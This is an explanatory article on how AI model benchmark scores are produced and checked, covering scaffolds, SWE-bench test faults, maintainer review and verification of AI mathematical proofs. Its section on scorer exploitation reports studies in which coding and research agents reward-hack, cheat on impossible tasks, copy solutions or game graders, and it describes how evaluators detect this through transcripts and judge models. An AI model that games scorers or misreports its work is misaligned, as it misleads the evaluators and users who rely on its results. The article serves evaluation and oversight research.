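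The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings as well as different scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the second at the "max" setting, and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high". The scaffold affected the scores far more than the reasoning setting did. As TNW points out, the model scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard one with maximum reasoning. The second scaffold was also cheaper, at about $17,300 for the "max" run compared with $26,100 in the standard one.

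The second scaffold seems fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold that let it write and run code, which people in the study could not do. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The 99.9% is useful for comparing models only alongside other models' scores with their own providers' context management. Those scores might be high too. Strands Agents, which makes scaffolds, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's software, against 30.16% on the standard scaffold. The claim is about the company's own product, so someone independent would need to repeat the test.

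A shared scaffold can favour one model over another, and a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its model. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, which names the scaffold and gives an error margin for each result, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% with the benchmark's scaffold and 66.3% with Google's. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% with the benchmark's scaffold and 69.7% with Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 8 points on the shared scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 3 when each model uses its own developer's scaffold, so someone promoting either model can choose the comparison that favours it.

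### How often systems exploit scorers

Published rates of scorer exploitation vary widely, largely because researchers look for it under different conditions. *BenchShield* (2026) found it in 314 of 456 agent runs, or 69%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two judge models agreed that 681 of 1,258 runs, or 54%, were reward hacking. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and in one set of 360 runs, agents cheated in 55, or 15%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a study in which agents with search tools found the answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions.

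None of these figures estimates how often an agent would exploit the scorer on ordinary work, because a planted shortcut makes exploitation easier and an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed. Definitions also differ, since *Every Model Cheats* counts failed attempts to cheat, while other studies count only successful ones.

Instructions also affect the rate of hacking. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. METR likewise believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat. Agents that rarely hack under a strict prohibition may therefore hack more often for a user who doesn't think to include one.

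An exploratory analysis in *Truthgate* suggests that agents often cheat early, not only after struggling for a while. The median cheat came at the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests. The number of failed test runs in a row distinguished cheating runs from honest ones no better than chance. Monitoring therefore has to be in place from the start rather than begin when an agent shows signs of trouble.

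### Finding exploited runs

To detect cheating, evaluators usually begin with the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each flagged run before anyone changes its score. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) uses an auditing agent for this first pass, which examines the files of every completed trial and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or cheating, with evidence.

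People still have to check the judge's flags, because when exploitation is rare, even a good judge can flag more honest runs than exploited ones. Suppose 2% of runs are exploited, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of honest runs. Among 1,000 runs, it would flag 18 exploited ones and about 29 honest ones.

The evidence can also be a tiny part of a long transcript. In HackBench, a set of 169 exploited research runs assembled for *Aligning Autoresearch*, hacking commands make up a median of 0.6% of a run's commands. A reviewer who samples a few pages would probably miss them. To screen real transcripts for candidates, HackBench's creators had a model read each one in eight pieces.

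The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.872. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. This is strong agreement, but it does not show that the judges were accurate, because overlooking the same kind of exploit would also raise their agreement. Planted shortcuts and impossible tasks help address this problem because researchers know in advance which behaviour to look for.

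The finished work may contain no sign of how the agent got its score. On one *BAITBENCH* task, the evidence for all 41 agreed cases came from the course of the run, not directly from the code. *Truthgate* keeps a record that the agent can't edit, and in three runs only that record showed what the agent had done. *BenchShield* inspects the benchmark before a run to find weaknesses an agent could exploit, then keeps detailed records during the run to show whether an attempt affected the score.

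Evaluators can also test the result itself by running submitted code on hidden tests that the agent couldn't reach, or by judging the same work with a second, separately built scorer. A submission that passes the first scorer and fails the second deserves a closer look, but disagreement alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the submission may contain an ordinary bug or one of the scorers may be faulty. A second scorer with the same weakness as the first would miss the exploit.

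### Three ways to count them

Evaluators who find exploited runs can count them as failures, exclude them or count them as successes. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, once each. It never exploits the scorer on the easy tasks and solves 40 of them. It exploits the scorer on 40 of the hard tasks and solves one of the other ten.

| Treatment of exploited runs | Calculation | Success rate |
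|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 41 of 100 | 41% |
| Excluded | 41 of 60 | 68% |
| Counted as successes | 81 of 100 | 81% |

If the agent had worked honestly throughout and solved a tenth of the hard tasks, its success rate would have been 45%. Excluding the cheating runs gives 68% because all of them were on hard tasks. Evaluators can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each level of difficulty and weighting each level by its share of the original test, which gives 45% here. But the rate for hard tasks is now based on only ten runs, and its 95% interval extends from under 1% to about 45%. That rate may also be too high, since the agent may have worked honestly only on the easiest of the hard tasks. METR had the same shortage of hard tasks when it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs.

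*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes exclusion more informative by reporting both a hack-free win rate (how often the agent wins games in which it doesn't hack) and a hack rate. It calculates the hack rate over a series of consecutive games, because hacking often starts only after the agent has gained some experience. The rate therefore depends on the length of the series. For example, an agent with an independent 5% chance of hacking in each game would hack at least once in 40% of ten-game series.

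It makes sense for an employer to count runs that exploited the scorer as failures, since they produce no usable work. Counting them as failures sets a lower limit on what the agent could have done legitimately, and counting them as successes sets an upper limit. Someone assessing dangerous capabilities may care more about the upper limit. A report should give both limits and apply the same rule to people who found a loophole.

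Closing the loophole and running the tasks again is better still, because it measures honest performance instead of assuming it. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, discloses that all four agent benchmarks the company used were vulnerable. Poolside fixed the flaw in the task files, used the repaired versions for every score it reported, and checked all the runs with a judge model and manual review. It found no significant reward hacking, although it had built the judge to detect specific strategies and could have missed others.

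### Disclosures that make gaming visible

Readers need to know how many variants a developer tried to estimate the selection effect, even roughly. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, luck adds about 20 points to the best score. It adds less if the variants differ in quality.

A record of every run should show which runs the developer rescored and why. Readers also need this record to match conditions. The developer should report the scaffold's version, settings and instructions, and any other scaffolds they tried. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because the scaffold kept better memory between steps.

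Reported costs should include every run made in search of a good result. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, but ARC Prize ran six reasoning settings with that scaffold, which cost about $118,000 in total. Because ARC Prize published all six results, readers can see that the other scores were nearly as high and that choosing the best one made little difference.

Transcripts let outsiders find problems that nobody suspected at the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, built a tool to search its old transcripts and found that models had cheated on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. Its guidance also cites SWE-bench, where public logs let people work out how a newly discovered loophole had affected earlier leaderboard results. Publishing every transcript could reveal secret benchmark tasks to future models, so the guidance suggests releasing data on a representative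 subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

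## Checking engineering work that passes its tests

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, even when nobody has exploited the tests, and correct code can fail. In SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The scorer then runs two sets of tests, which Epoch AI calls fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and check whether the patch broke anything else. Developers usually wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them, and one that works only in the cases they cover can pass.

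### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

Suppose a share $q$ of a model's solutions is correct, and the tests wrongly reject a share $r$ of the correct solutions and wrongly accept a share $f$ of the incorrect ones. The model's score is then

$$q(1-r)+(1-q)f.$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%, these errors change the scores but not the ranking. With $r$ at 10% and $f$ at 20%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 62%, and one that is right half the time scores 55%. A perfect model would score only 90%, and its developer might spend months looking for a weakness the model doesn't have.

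Errors in the tests can change the ranking when they affect some models more than others. In an invented example, models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and B could score higher even though A solves more of them. A often chooses its own function names, which some tests don't accept, while B has memorised names from these projects. B's patches often handle only the case in the problem description, but that may be the only case the tests cover.

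| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 50 |
| Correct solutions that the tests reject | 10 | 2 |
| Incorrect solutions that the tests accept | 4 | 12 |
| Score | 54 | 60 |

With only the wrong rejections, A would lead by two points, 50 to 48, and with only the wrong acceptances it would also lead by two, 64 to 62. With both kinds of error, B leads by six. Someone who chose B for its score would also find that a fifth of its passing solutions are wrong, compared with 7% of A's.

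To estimate how often tests pass incorrect solutions and how often they fail correct ones, researchers have to check some solutions that passed and some that failed.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of memorised solutions and faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

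The audit began with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, reading the project's code and running its tests as needed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers assessed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

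OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The first three faults mostly cause the tests to reject good work, while low coverage lets bad work through. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. Engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Agents may find this fault harder to notice because a wrongly accepted patch produces no error message to investigate.

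Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. The engineers may also have been too ready to find faults. They reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of the 286. Either the filter was very accurate or the reviewers expected problems, and OpenAI could have tested which by mixing in some unflagged tasks. The audit also lacked an independent check. OpenAI designed the filter, ran the agents and trained the engineers, and its own models compete on the benchmark.

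A model can still pass a broken task. The model with the best published score, 80.3%, passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are not broken, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage was the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 had some other main fault, such as an unstated requirement. The model could have passed some of these by correctly guessing a project's habits or by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

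Scores on SWE-bench Verified have reached a similar point. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), a study of unneeded changes in passing patches, the strongest of 18 models passed 89.4% of the tasks. OpenAI's earlier audit implies that a model without inside knowledge could pass only about 84%. Either some of the tasks OpenAI considered faulty can be solved fairly, or the model passed some tasks from memory.

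### Testing the tests

Benchmark developers can look for many of these faults before they publish. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which its authors compiled from their own experience, a survey of good practice and previously reported faults. They found that errors in task setup or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, as when a true success rate of 20% appears as 40%. For example, τ-bench, which simulates customer service, counted empty responses as successes. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with unusually complex scoring, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

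Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench, because any points it earned would have been a scoring error. *SWE-Clar* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its agents build software for clients whose requirements are incomplete, and the code they start from fails the tests for all 512 requirements. The developers also ran the tests on three finished programs for each of the 100 tasks. The tests always accepted the reference solution and a different but equivalent one, and always rejected a version with a deliberate mistake. The equivalent solution helps show whether the tests are too strict, which the reference solution alone can't reveal.

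These checks have gaps. The developers aimed each deliberate mistake at one requirement and covered only about a fifth of the 512 requirements this way. Planted mistakes are probably easier to catch than the subtle ones agents make. Because GPT-6 Astra helped write both the tests and the reference solutions, a misunderstanding that affected both would go unnoticed.

Another easy check is to run the original developers' code through the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* did this for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks, and four of the developers' own patches failed. The patch, the tests or the computer setup could be at fault, and until someone finds out which, a model's failure on those tasks is weak evidence that its code is wrong.

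### Would the maintainers accept it?

Tests mostly check what code does, while a project's maintainers also have to read it and change it later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real problems from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to solve. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests on 38% of its runs (plus or minus 19 points). METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

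METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 problems and judged whether the project could merge it (add it to the main version of the software) without substantial extra work. They decided that none of the 15 could be merged this way, including the four that had passed the tests. None of those four came with adequate tests of its own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other quality problems. One had an error in its main function that the tests had missed.

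Four passing patches are very little evidence. Even if maintainers would merge half of all such patches, there is about a 6% chance that none of four would qualify. The reviewers also didn't maintain these projects, and they judged the code by comparing it with the human version. Sometimes neither version was clearly right. In one task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the human's returned nothing. The instructions didn't make clear which was right, and both passed the tests.

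METR (2026) improved on this with its study of SWE-bench patches, which found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. Two of the four maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The 296 AI patches they reviewed addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

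METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, but they could have recognised human patches already in their projects, and AI code often has a recognisable style. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. This helped the AI, because METR had not asked the agents to write any. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally run.

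Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

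After METR adjusted for the maintainers' 68% acceptance of human patches, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted patches that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI results hardly changed, so fussiness over final details can't fully explain the gap.

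The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty, which alone means that a model's adjusted score of 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to separate differences between the projects from differences between their reviewers.

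METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it had them review failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 19%, and METR did not choose the sample at random. Even so, correcting for the observed rate changed the results little.

The choice of scorer can also greatly change a time horizon. Using the benchmark's estimates of how long each problem takes a person, METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about eight minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because most of the problems fall in a narrow range of lengths. METR also found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included. Neither study gives the size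 of the gap for the models of late 2026.

### The chance to revise

The agents in both studies had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises. METR raises this objection to its own study and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The human patches it used as a baseline were the final versions that the projects had merged. METR therefore compared agents' first drafts with people's finished work, and people's first drafts would probably have scored below 68%.

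This is a strong objection to the conclusion that half of the passing code is useless. Much of it may need only a few comments and another attempt. But the test score is still misleading for anyone who plans to use the code without review, and someone has to write those comments. A fairer study would return human and AI patches with the same kind of feedback, then measure how many rounds and how much reviewer time each needed before it was ready to merge.

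In 2025, METR staff roughly estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's 15 patches mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to solve the problems, so by these estimates an agent could save time even if none of its patches were mergeable as written. The estimates may be optimistic because the people making them had the human solution in front of them and already knew what a good patch looked like. In METR's trial from the same period, experienced developers on similar projects took longer when they used AI.

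*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) scores models both on the tasks they complete and on a second measure that deducts points for the feedback they needed along the way. GPT-6 Astra completed 44 of the 61 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models each completed 43. The second measure separates the models more clearly, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 46.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 40.8%. That difference should matter more than one extra completed task to an employer whose reviewers are already busy.

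### Most of the requirements, or all of them

A patch can satisfy nearly every requirement and still be unusable. Co-Design Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, tests for this with 273 requests to change existing software. Each task has about 8.5 hidden acceptance criteria, for a total of 2,331. According to the news site Arab48, GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of a task's criteria on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. It ranked first of ten models on both measures. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.1% and met every criterion in 18.3% of tasks, and Grok 4.6 came last with 51.1% and 6.6%.

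The two figures for GPT-6 Astra are consistent because missing one criterion is enough to fail a task. If it had a 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would complete only about 5% of tasks with eight or nine criteria. The actual rate is five times that, so the missed criteria must be concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it met about 59% of the criteria on average, so many of those results still needed substantial work.

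The tasks are difficult partly because the researchers searched more than 26,000 real programming sessions for cases in which users had to rephrase a request, repeat instructions or undo an AI tool's changes. Menow's *Créer une application avec l'IA*, a French article about the benchmark, rightly warns against treating the results as a failure rate for all uses of AI. The agents also couldn't ask questions. AI judges scored the results, with a separate check on positive and partial verdicts. Arab48 gives no human baseline. A developer working from the same fixed instructions would probably miss some hidden criteria too.

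The scaffold also had a large effect. On changes across whole projects, a smaller model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 family scored 0.560 with the company's own scaffold, Qwen Code, and 0.749 with another, OpenCode. The researchers recommend that rankings name the model and scaffold together.

A model that passes more checks on average can fully complete fewer tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which has agents build 47 computer games, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91.3% of one set of checks on average and Claude Opus 5 passed 90.4%, but Claude Opus 5 met every requirement for 24 games and GPT-5.6 Sol for only 21. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 93.2%, but missed at least one requirement in 21 of the 47 games. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* reports a similar reversal. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met more of the final requirements on average, 86.5%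 compared with 82.2%.

An average is more useful to someone who will finish the work by hand, provided that the criteria matter about equally, which they usually don't. Menow gives the example of an application that updates a price in a table but not in the total. Most of its features may work, but the invoice shouldn't be sent. Complete success is the better measure for work that goes straight into use, but the rate depends on how many requirements the developers included. Adding requirements can lower it but not raise it, while splitting the same requirements more finely leaves it unchanged. Complete success rates from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

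### Success on every run

An employer who gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run will succeed on all eight runs only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). Best-of-eight scoring would score the same agent above 99.9%. To have a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.4% per run.

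Averages are as misleading here as they are for best-of-k scores, but in the opposite direction. One agent may succeed 90% of the time on every task, and another may always succeed on nine-tenths of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 90%. The first succeeds eight times out of eight on 43% of the tasks, and the second does so on 90% of them. So this figure, too, needs a separate estimate for each task. If an agent succeeded on $c$ of $n$ runs at a task, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

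$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Eight successes in ten runs give 22% for five runs, whereas $0.8^5$ would give 33%.

The outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measure, the average of $(2s-1)^2$ where $s$ is the success rate on a task, is closely related. Because $(2s-1)^2 = 1-4s(1-s)$, an agent with average success rate $a$ and consistency $C$ has a chance of

$$a-\frac{1-C}{4}$$

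of succeeding on both of two runs at a randomly chosen task. With an average of 75% and a consistency of 0.6, that chance is 65%. Two agents with the same average can thus be compared directly by how much a repeat run costs them. Since consistency was low throughout their study, the average success rate noticeably overstated how often a user could expect the same task to work twice.

Small numbers of runs make inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of zero. But five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five will have the same result by luck. The agent's consistency would therefore average 0.2 if it were calculated directly from the observed success rates.

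High reliability also takes many runs to establish. At the 95% confidence level, eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. To show that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time on a kind of task, researchers would need nearly 370 independent runs without a failure, and a scorer that almost never accepts bad work. If 2% of the passes were wrong, the agent's real success rate could be no higher than 98%, however many runs the researchers added.

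## Checking proofs and scientific findings

Software tests work because somebody already knows what the program should do. When a company announces that its AI has solved a problem no person had solved, there is no answer key and no human score for comparison. People's success rate on open problems is zero because a problem leaves the list once someone solves it. That rate is also a poor measure of difficulty, because some open problems have had far more attention than others. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some became central to whole subfields, while many others attracted little attention and eventually proved easy.

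Readers of an announced AI result need to know whether it is correct, whether it is new, and how many attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed what such announcements usually leave out: the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

### Five checks, from strongest to weakest

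Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the ways of verifying a result by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. The main ones are:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement may differ from the claim in words |
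| Executable tests | The result holds in the cases tested | Other cases |
| Laboratory replication | Another group can obtain the same measurements | The interpretation of the measurements |
| Expert reading | A competent person found no error | Errors the reader missed |
| A model's opinion | A model found no error | Errors the model missed, including any it shares with the system that wrote the work |

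This order holds for typical cases, but a computation can sometimes settle a question as firmly as a proof. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Any counterexample sends two different points to the same place, so exact algebra software can confirm it by computing the determinant and evaluating the map at those two points.

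Expert reading is one of the weaker checks because it depends on one person's attention. But it is the main way to find out whether a result matters and who deserves credit for it, and the stronger checks don't settle either question.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This checking is mechanical, so it also works for proofs too long for anyone to read.

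In November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified it a day after its release. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export of the code so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

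The two organisations certified the statement as well as the proof, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The proof is then trivial, since every such number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept it. Only a person who read the definition would notice that the proof shows nothing about primes.

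A paper's written proof can also differ from its Lean proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Lean checked only the proof in the code, so mathematicians who want to build on the written proof still have to check it themselves.

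The lack of a Lean proof is not evidence that a result is wrong, because writing one can be a huge project. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

Lean doesn't check novelty either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results that OpenAI says resolve or substantially advance long-standing open problems. It had also said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results use ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. Readers who didn't know about the earlier work would overestimate how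 much the model had contributed, though using earlier ideas is normal in mathematics and the results may still be new.

### Model graders and expert readers

Most proofs are written in prose, so someone has to read them to check them. In October 2026, First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty experts for two days to grade anonymous solutions by five AI systems to ten problems. The experts judged correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. The problems were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. A wrong answer could earn a negative score, which gave systems a reason not to submit a proof they couldn't complete.

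First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a scaffold called ProofCouncil that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A proof checker would have missed inadequate citations in otherwise correct solutions.

Model graders would be much cheaper than thirty experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench to measure how well models grade solutions. It contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, each with a grade from a human expert. A model must label each solution as correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) or incorrect (0). The four labels are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

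Luong and colleagues also built two graders from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first checks final answers against known ones and agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers, or 98.9%. The second grades whole proofs, and its scores correlated highly with those of human experts. The team still used human grades for its main proof results because it did not consider the grader a perfect substitute.

A model grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the grader is unreliable on a single proof. If it makes similar mistakes with every system's proofs, it may still rank the systems correctly. But when correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs it accepts can be wrong. If 2% of attempts at open problems succeed, and the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, only about 16% of the accepted proofs are correct. The proof grader also had a reference solution to compare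 each proof with, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

Olympiad grading also penalizes small errors lightly. An "almost correct" proof loses one point out of seven, while a small error in a research paper can invalidate its main result.

In 2026, experts still decided whether research proofs were correct. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described such proofs as hard to verify without expert review, and First Proof still used human graders in October, although agents based on Claude had graded some of that year's olympiad entries. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), its output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.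 A model might respond this way to any surprising claim, so the answer is weak evidence against the result unless someone also tests the model on surprising results known to be true.

### Two or five out of 68

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, measures how often AI solves open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for ones that were significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It has no internet access, but can use an offline collection of papers and a computer algebra system. It must deliver a proof or disproof in Lean.

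Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
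| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first count, two out of 68, estimates how many problems the model would solve with one attempt at each for up to $300. It is probably quite stable for this model, because every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded within that budget, and every solution to the other three cost more. The second count, five out of 68, is how many problems the model can solve with repeated attempts and more spending. It resembles a best-of-k score, but the budgets and numbers of attempts varied, so it can't be used to compare models.

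The costs also differ. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Reporting only that GPT-6 Astra proved problem 548 for $363 would leave out 172 failed attempts at other problems.

Both counts may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that finds a proof but can't write it in Lean gets no credit. Errors in the formal statements could also affect the counts. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18. Epoch AI found no errors in an initial review, but said that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was looking for more reviewers.

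By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI (2026). No model it had tested by then had training data from after June, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before those models' training cutoff and compare all models on the rest, but the test will shrink each time.

Benchmarks with known answers also need checking. In the original FrontierMath, a program compares each answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and an answer that repeats the problem author's mistake is marked correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable.

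### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

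OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable solution to about 9% of them. But this isn't a proper success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, and some of those may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which it hasn't done.

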